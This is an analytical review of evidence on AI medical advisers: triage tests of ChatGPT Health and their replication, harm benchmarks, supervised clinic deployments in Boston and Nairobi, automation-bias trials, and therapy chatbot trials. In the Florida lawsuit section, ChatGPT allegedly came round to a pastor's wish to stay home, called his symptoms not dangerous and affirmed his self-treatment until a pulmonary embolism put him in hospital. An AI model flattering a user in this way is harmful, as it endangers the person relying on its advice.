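The headline figure of 33 errors in 64 responses comes from four vignettes about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounts for 28 of the errors. The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the fuller version of the vignette, the patient's blood oxygen is slightly low and carbon dioxide slightly raised, which the researchers interpret as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often noted the warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and chose C.

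The other five errors were on the ketoacidosis vignette with laboratory results. Again, ChatGPT Health usually named the condition and then pointed to reassuring findings, such as normal potassium. When the vignette contained only symptoms, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department all 16 times. With so few cases the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to doubt that giving an adviser more of a patient's records always makes its advice safer.

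One of the journal's reviewers objected that four vignettes were too few to support the study's main claim, so Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta). It answered correctly all 128 times. They concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. Pooling the two sets would give an under-triage rate of 33 in 192, or 17%, so the headline rate depends on which emergencies the researchers counted.

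The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 128 responses covered only four illnesses and, as the same reviewer noted, the variants had little effect on the output. If each illness is treated as one independent case, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 53% on the failure rate for classic emergencies.

### Played-down symptoms and crisis banners

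Friends or relatives who played down the symptoms had no significant effect on the cases with one correct answer. In the cases with two acceptable answers, ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline recommendation in 13.3% of responses when someone played down the symptoms and in 3.3% when nobody did. According to the paper's abstract, most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow, at 21 of 40. The study shows that such remarks can sway the advice in borderline cases, but it provides little evidence that they make it dangerous, because nearly all these responses stayed within the acceptable range.

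The researchers found no significant effect of race, gender or obstacles to care, but there were too few errors to rule one out. The estimate for race was compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage.

ChatGPT Health can also display a "Help is available" banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. The researchers then tested 14 vignettes, two versions each of seven scenarios, and collected 224 responses. The banner appeared at least once for four of the 14 vignettes.

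In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describes the alerts as inverted relative to clinical risk. The full results look more erratic than inverted. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the person had thought of a method, and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they hadn't. The researchers told reviewers that they saw no systematic relationship with severity. A missing banner doesn't mean that the reply failed to urge the person to get help. In the mental health vignettes with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in one of 64 responses. Even so, nobody could rely on the banner as a safety feature, because it disappears when a user adds a normal blood test.

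### The replication

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of the result came from the test's exam-like format. In their first study, they gave 17 of their own scenarios to five models, sometimes with the original instructions and sometimes as ordinary patient messages. The models did 6.4 percentage points better with the ordinary messages.

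The largest effect was in an asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times in each format without changing its medical content. When asked to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. All three recommended emergency care all 25 times when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

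An earlier version of the paper, which contained only the first study, argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The second study did not support that claim. The researchers gave six models the 60 original vignettes in four formats, using the variant that describes a white man with no added remarks or obstacles. A physician checked that the patient-style versions preserved the facts and the urgency.

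| Format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| **Original wording, letter answer** | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| **Original wording, free answer** | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| **Patient-style wording, free answer** | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| **Patient-style wording, letter answer** | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Forcing the models to answer with a letter had caused failures in the first study, but here it reduced them. This is partly because of how the researchers scored the free answers. Two LLMs read each answer and assigned it a letter for its main recommendation, ignoring any advice that depended on a condition. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no letter for "today", so the LLM judges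 often scored this as C. Every free answer counted as under-triage on the four emergencies was a C.

About 60% of all the free answers contained conditional advice of this kind, and 37% asked the patient a question. A physician reviewed two of the emergency answers scored as C and considered both safe, but two is a very small sample, and the advice is safe only if the patient follows it. Someone with ketoacidosis would have to find a meter, understand the reading and act on it, and the Oxford participants often failed to use much simpler advice.

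### What the replication does and does not undermine

The replication makes it unreasonable to read 52% as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses in ordinary use. Four vignettes were too few to support such an estimate, and on those four the rate ranged from 17% to 50% in the same six models depending on the format. The replication also weakens the original authors' argument that their error rates are probably a lower bound because real users describe symptoms less clearly. Real users can also answer questions, which the test prohibited. But a conversation may not help if the chatbot doesn't ask any, and the models in the Oxford trial seldom did.

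Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work, so their replication does not show that the product is safe. They tested other models directly, whereas ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, according to the Mount Sinai team's log. Results from newer or larger models may be better only because those models are more capable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that the models generated a new answer for each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

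They suggest that the fairest comparison for their results is ChatGPT Health's performance on the white male variant alone, where it made one error in four answers. This comparison overstates the product's accuracy, because one of its three correct answers was for asthma without test results, a vignette it got wrong in the other 15 variants. The six models in the replication also usually chose less than emergency care for that vignette, in every format.

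Physicians disagree about the asthma case. The original team's three physicians agreed closely with one another across the whole set of vignettes, and guidelines supported their choice of D. The physician who audited the replication did not think that D was the only defensible answer for a patient who can still speak in full sentences. If the auditor is right, 28 of the 33 errors become debatable. But "within 24–48 hours" would still be a poor instruction for someone whose breathing has been getting worse for 12 hours, and most of the models in the replication advised being seen the same day. The replication did not re-examine ChatGPT Health's behaviour on mild cases or crisis banners, so it does not affect those findings.

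Ramaswamy and colleagues had answered some of these objections during peer review. They told reviewers that they chose the letter format to make scoring reproducible and had not tried other wordings. They added the format to the paper's limitations. They also conceded that the emergency sample was small but maintained that the failures in it were unambiguous. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. The point about typical use is fair, and the updates are a reason to repeat the test on the version that OpenAI released in July.

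*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's commentary, interprets this test and the Oxford trial as showing that chatbots do well with orderly case descriptions and badly with incomplete ones. The Oxford results support that interpretation, but the ChatGPT Health results don't, because ChatGPT Health made its worst errors on orderly, complete cases, half of which included laboratory results.

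### Severe harm in answers to doctors' questions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), a larger study of dangerous advice, found a very different range of rates. It used 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. An answer had the potential for severe harm if it recommended or left out an action and all three physicians considered that choice severely harmful.

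The recommendations of 20 LLMs and four AI tools designed for clinicians had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which search medical references before answering, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Every system did better than recommending nothing, which would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. That is a low standard, because a doctor waiting for a specialist's reply usually does something in the meantime.

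These figures measure what could happen if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan. The automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it, which probably raises the rates. Doctors can also notice what is missing. In the same paper, 101 physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than without AI, though they left out many of its appropriate suggestions, much as the Oxford participants had.

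Doctors wrote the questions, so the cases don't test the preformulation gap, and most were puzzling but not urgent. The clinical tool's 2.9% rate therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot would endanger a member of the public with chest pain, and it can't be compared with the 52% from Mount Sinai.

### Testing when a chatbot should ask and when it should act

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) comes closer to a patient's situation. Two of the three researchers also worked on the paper about the preformulation gap. They took 500 cases from medical dialogues and patients' messages and used GPT-5.5 to rewrite each as one to three messages from a patient. After each message, the tested model sees everything the patient has written so far and answers in its own words. GPT-5.5 then classifies the answer as asking for information, advising self-care, recommending non-urgent care or recommending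 urgent care. A model can therefore get credit for asking a question, which the Mount Sinai test did not allow.

When the patient had not yet provided enough information, the 11 models chose to ask for more only 19.0% of the time. A brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment instead. They did better with urgent cases, recommending urgent care in about three-quarters of them with or without the instruction.

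With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases, the lowest rate of any model. But it also recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases where it should have asked a question or advised self-care. An under-triage rate therefore needs to be read alongside an over-triage rate, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage anybody but would be useless for deciding whether to go.

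The test has its own limits. Only 51 of the 269 scored points called for urgent care, so GPT-5.5's 9.8% miss rate represents five misses. Many replies mix advice with questions, but the classifier has to assign each one a single action. Two people checked 120 of the classifier's decisions, and one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%. The patient's messages were also fixed in advance, so the models never received answers to their questions.

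Averages can hide the most dangerous errors, even in a much larger sample. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two LLM triage tools on 10,030 hospital emergency records. The more accurate tool under-triaged 13.1% of all patients but 67.1% of those in the most urgent category, although nearly always by only one level. Adding explicit rules to the model increased overall under-triage to 29.8%.

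### The Florida lawsuit

The Florida pastor's lawsuit concerns ChatGPT as it was in 2025, before ChatGPT Health existed. Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* reports that the plaintiff, Scott Winters, 55, filed the case in San Francisco County Superior Court with support from several advocacy groups. MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine, and that the complaint concerns GPT-4o.

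Winters alleges that he asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells, one of which had forced him to stop mid-sermon. According to *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026), which cites the *New York Times*, the chatbot gradually stopped recommending a doctor and told him that his symptoms were "not something dangerous". It also allegedly told him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, ChatGPT allegedly replied that most people wouldn't understand that he was recalibrating his nervous system at home. He spent weeks in a recliner before he went into hospital with the pulmonary embolism.

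According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, OpenAI told the *Times* that it tells people in its terms of service not to use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. OpenAI attaches a similar disclaimer to ChatGPT Health.

If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT gave the right advice at first but abandoned it over weeks of conversation with a man who was inclined to stay at home. The Mount Sinai test and its replication scored answers to single messages, so neither could have detected such a change.

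## AI advisers supervised by clinicians in working clinics

Some clinics now use AI advisers under the supervision of clinicians, which neither the Florida pastor nor the participants in the Oxford trial had. In Boston, physicians watched a Google system interview patients and never had to stop it. In Kenya, a tool that warned clinicians of possible errors improved their notes and treatment plans, but a randomised trial found no significant effect on patients' outcomes. Experiments with doctors suggest that supervision only partly guards against an unreliable adviser, because doctors catch some of its errors and adopt others.

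### Google's patient interviews in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an LLM system that Google designed to interview patients. Between April and November 2025, patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers, invited corrections and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The clinic sent the doctor the transcript and a summary before the visit.

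A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The researchers told these supervisors to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- they feared that the patient would harm themselves or someone else;
- the conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress;
- they saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes they had noticed. Of the 114 patients who started a conversation, 100 finished it. The analysis covered the 98 of those who went on to their appointment.

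No supervisor stopped a conversation, but supervisors made three remarks to patients. In the first, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and in the second, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. The first two remarks suggest that supervisors can add something important even when they don't stop a conversation for safety.

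Patients and physicians both rated most of the conversations favourably, although physicians gave higher ratings. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Patients' general attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but they completed the attitude survey after also talking to the supervising doctor, whose reassurance may have contributed.

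The doctors who then saw the patients returned 60 surveys, and in 16 they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. In the other 44, they called it helpful 75% of the time and said they trusted the information 64% of the time. In 57% of cases, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. This suggests that AMIE influenced care, but it doesn't show whether the influence was good.

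Three physicians judged AMIE's diagnoses by reviewing each patient's records eight weeks after the visit. AMIE's list of diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases and put it first in 55. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and the doctor who made it could already have read AMIE's list, which may have made AMIE look more accurate than it was. In a blinded comparison of management plans, physicians found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the doctors', but they rated the doctors' as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors, unlike AMIE, could examine the patient and read the medical record.

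### What the Boston study can show

None of the 98 conversations had a safety stop, so by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. After 50 conversations, the team replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. Each model handled only about 50 conversations, so the rate for either version could be as high as about 6%.

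These limits apply only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. AMIE never had to send anyone to hospital, so the study provides no evidence about under-triage, the error that caused most concern in the test of ChatGPT Health. The screening also missed two patients whose real concerns turned out during the chat to involve pregnancy and mental health, and an adviser open to the public would see many people with such concerns.

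The study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have by going straight to the doctor. Patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed what they typed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work, and many of the researchers are Google employees. The study does show that patients at one teaching hospital would complete such an interview, and that the system caused no obvious trouble with a doctor watching every exchange, a level of supervision few clinics could afford. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, which could provide the missing comparison.

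### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and often works without a doctor. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect, and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed it. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the problem on any other day, which may be true but can't be verified.

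AI Consult runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, the tool returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their plan.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to receive the alerts. For the rest, the tool ran without showing alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had received the alerts.

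| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| **History-taking** | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| **Investigations** | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| **Diagnosis** | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| **Treatment** | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

In the main period, AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The reported reductions imply that clinicians who had it still made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits and treatment errors in about 49%.

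The reviewers judged clinicians' written notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, clinicians using it typically wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better records of the same care. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only modestly about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the reviewers.

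### How clinicians' use changed the effect

During the first month, clinicians with AI Consult finished 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and considered most of them sound, so they started a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. Engineers had also fixed a delay that made the advice arrive too late to be useful. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

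The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors became statistically significant only in this second period. Because Penda changed the software and the way it managed clinicians at around the same time, the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. A clinic that installs the same model without the coaching therefore can't assume it will get the same results.

Clinicians also had to spend more time with patients, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. They seem to have learned from the alerts, since the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They may have improved at caring for patients or at writing notes that didn't trigger red alerts.

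Two patients died after visits in which the clinician did not see, or may not have seen, AI Consult's advice. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in the study's first month. The tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group, where the tool generated several red alerts but did not display them. Reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the advice.

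### Whether patients got better

Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call, and of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate ones.

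A later trial followed patients more thoroughly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know each patient's group decided which events counted as treatment failure.

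Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the control group.

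The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. In a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. These gains may be too small to change most patients' outcomes within two weeks, since many recover from minor infections whatever a clinician does.

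The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool, AI Consult, as safe. Reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to it, but the study was too small to detect rare severe harms, according to the trial's own discussion. If each of the 4,693 patients in the AI group counts as an independent case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.06% for the rate of serious harm. At that upper limit, the 400,000 visits that Penda handles each year would lead to roughly 250 serious harms.

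### Harmful advice that clinicians accepted

An audit of an earlier version of AI Consult gives the most direct evidence on supervision in a working clinic. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The tool made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinician's final notes. Supervision therefore reduced the share of visits with harmful advice from 7.8% in the tool's recommendations to 4.6% in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool also led clinicians to remove a risk present in their original notes.

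Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own staff had earlier reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate of harmful recommendations had been 7.8%, a sample of 100 would have contained none only about three times in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The reviewers may have applied different standards, or the tool may have changed between the two reviews.

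Clinicians in the 2026 trial more often erred by not fully following sound advice than by following bad advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 195 completely and ignored 232. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Since only 82 alerts fell short of the "mostly safe and appropriate" rating, at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to sound advice.

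### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can rarely tell what a doctor in a real clinic would have done without the AI, so they have also tested doctors on written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output without enough scrutiny. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an LLM's answers critically. They diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations offered to half of the doctors for three of the cases.

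Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Both groups had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The errors were also far more common than they would be in a useful product. Doctors might become more suspicious after noticing several errors, but less alert if errors are rare.

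*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did. The researchers did not randomise the citations, so the difference may partly reflect doctors reading sources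 more generously when they already found the answer convincing.

### Evidence that doctors do better with AI

The same doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Part of the gain could have come from looking at the question a second time, since every doctor answered alone first and the study had no control group.

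Randomised trials have had mixed but increasingly favourable results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. In a second trial by Goh and others, summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a third trial, published in 2026, doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors in the study by Wu and colleagues also wrote better plans with AI than without it.

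These results are compatible with the evidence on automation bias, because doctors who follow a usually correct adviser can score higher on average and still adopt some of its errors.

In some studies, doctors supervising an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that their AI system was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, while doctors using it were right in 608. The doctors avoided 31 of its errors by keeping their own correct answers, but they answered wrongly 67 times when the AI was right, so they doubted it too often. This doesn't mean that the AI should have worked alone, because exam questions give equal weight to every error.

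Supervisors also provide more protection when they know something the AI doesn't. The Boston supervisors could question the patient after the chat, and the treating doctors could examine the patient. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary can't notice a symptom the AI failed to ask about. Reviewers also need time, and the Boston doctors often hadn't read AMIE's material before the visit. A clinic that relies on physicians to review an AI's diagnoses or prescription renewals therefore needs to measure how many of its errors they catch under their normal workload.

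## Trials of therapy chatbots and the rules on offering them

People also use chatbots as therapists, usually without clinicians like those who supervised the systems in Boston and Nairobi. In several randomised trials since 2025, chatbots built for therapy eased depression or anxiety compared with no treatment. It is much less clear whether they do better than a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the trials were too small to show that a therapy chatbot is safe to use alone in a crisis. US regulators disagree about whether good trial results should be enough for a company to be allowed to offer a therapy chatbot.

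### What a reliable therapist does

Much of a therapist's work can't be marked right or wrong, as advice about a rash can, because it involves no fact to check. A client who mentions giving away his record collection may be making space at home or preparing for suicide, and the therapist has to notice the second possibility and ask about it. A client who believes that her neighbours are poisoning her needs someone who takes her fear seriously without agreeing that they are.

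Therapists also keep boundaries, which includes admitting when a problem is beyond their skills and not encouraging clients to depend on them. They connect things a client says weeks apart. If a client with bipolar disorder says in March that she has stopped taking her lithium and in May that she hardly needs sleep, her therapist should suspect mania.

In *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies and drew up guidelines that cover some of these duties. For example, a chatbot should make clear which situations it can't handle and direct people at risk of self-harm to professional help. When they applied the guidelines to Woebot, a well-known therapy chatbot, they found that its maker described training it to detect worrying language but gave no figures for how accurately it did so.

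Chatbots seem better at expressing warmth than at exercising judgement. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot showed a great deal of empathy but was inconsistent at adapting the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) to each user. CBT teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

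### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire have been developing a therapy chatbot called Therabot since 2019. They trained it on therapist-patient dialogues that experts wrote using the principles of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, tested Therabot in the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. It was published in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025. The researchers recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All of them had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder.

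The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot on their phones and the other 104 to a waiting-list control group, which had no access to the chatbot during the study. The app prompted the first group every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Those who used Therabot spent about six hours on it and sent 260 messages on average.

After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among users at risk of an eating disorder. These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Among participants with depression, scores fell by about 7.9 points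 for those using Therabot and 4.2 points for those on the waiting list. More than half of the improvement therefore probably had nothing to do with the chatbot, although the remaining 3.7 points are a substantial benefit.

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, described the results as comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial didn't assign anyone to a human therapist, so he was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial comparing Therabot with in-person therapy of similar length.

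Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a therapist. Therapists regard this bond, known as the therapeutic alliance, as essential to successful treatment. The ratings measure users' trust in the chatbot but do not establish that it was trustworthy.

Staff monitored the conversations in the Therabot trial. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with a team ready to intervene. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 users would need about 14,000 safety interventions over a similar period. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

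The trial can also establish little about emergencies, because it included only 15 interventions. Even if Therabot and its staff handled all 15 well, the true rate of mishandling could be as high as 18%, using the calculation behind the rule of three.

### Flourish and the larger trials of 2026

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an app called Flourish on people who were not seeking treatment. They recruited 486 undergraduates at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College in autumn 2024. Half received the app and instructions to use it at least two days a week for six weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It talked to students about their mood and suggested activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment.

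By the sixth week, students using the Flourish app reported more positive emotions than the control group. The groups' averages differed by 0.33 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary). The app's users also reported slightly less loneliness and more resilience. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly, which may be because most of the students were not ill.

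The evidence for these benefits is fragile. Cachia and colleagues compared how eight main measures changed over time and found significant differences in six, with *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.04. None would remain significant under the strictest common correction for testing eight measures at once, though that correction is harsh when the measures overlap as much as these do. Only 43% of students used the app as often as instructed throughout the study. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third owns shares in it.

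A larger trial randomly assigned 977 already distressed students in Israel to spend 12 weeks using a chatbot called Kai, in face-to-face group therapy or on a waiting list (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*). Licensed clinicians reviewed messages that Kai's software flagged as risky.

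| Average anxiety score (0–21) | Before | After 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kai** | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| **Group therapy** | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| **Waiting list** | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

Kai's advantage over the waiting list was about two points, and more than half of it came from students on the waiting list becoming more anxious. The advantage is still real, since the waiting list shows what would probably have happened to Kai's users without help, but their own anxiety fell only slightly. Group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so outperforming it is weak evidence that Kai could match effective treatment from a human therapist.

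ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a paper on Kai with 995 students. The two papers have such similar designs and results that they may well share participants, so they can't be assumed to confirm each other independently. It reports no serious adverse events among the 336 students who used Kai, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%.

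The largest of these trials took place in Mexico, where researchers offered an app called Mindsurf to half of 1,964 women with at least mild distress. According to *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*, a summary from the research institute RFBerlin, mental health improved by about 0.3 standard deviations over six months. Moderate or severe depression was 12.6 percentage points less common among women offered the app than in the control group. Mindsurf combines a chatbot with a mood diary, audio exercises and self-assessments, so the trial can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

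The share of women using Mindsurf fell from 82% in the first week to 22% after three months, yet the benefits lasted. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2026) attributes this to habits the women kept up after they stopped using the app. If so, a therapy app may not need to keep people using it for long, which would make such apps easier to reconcile with a therapist's duty to avoid dependence.

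Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* that access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year.

### How the control group changes the effect size

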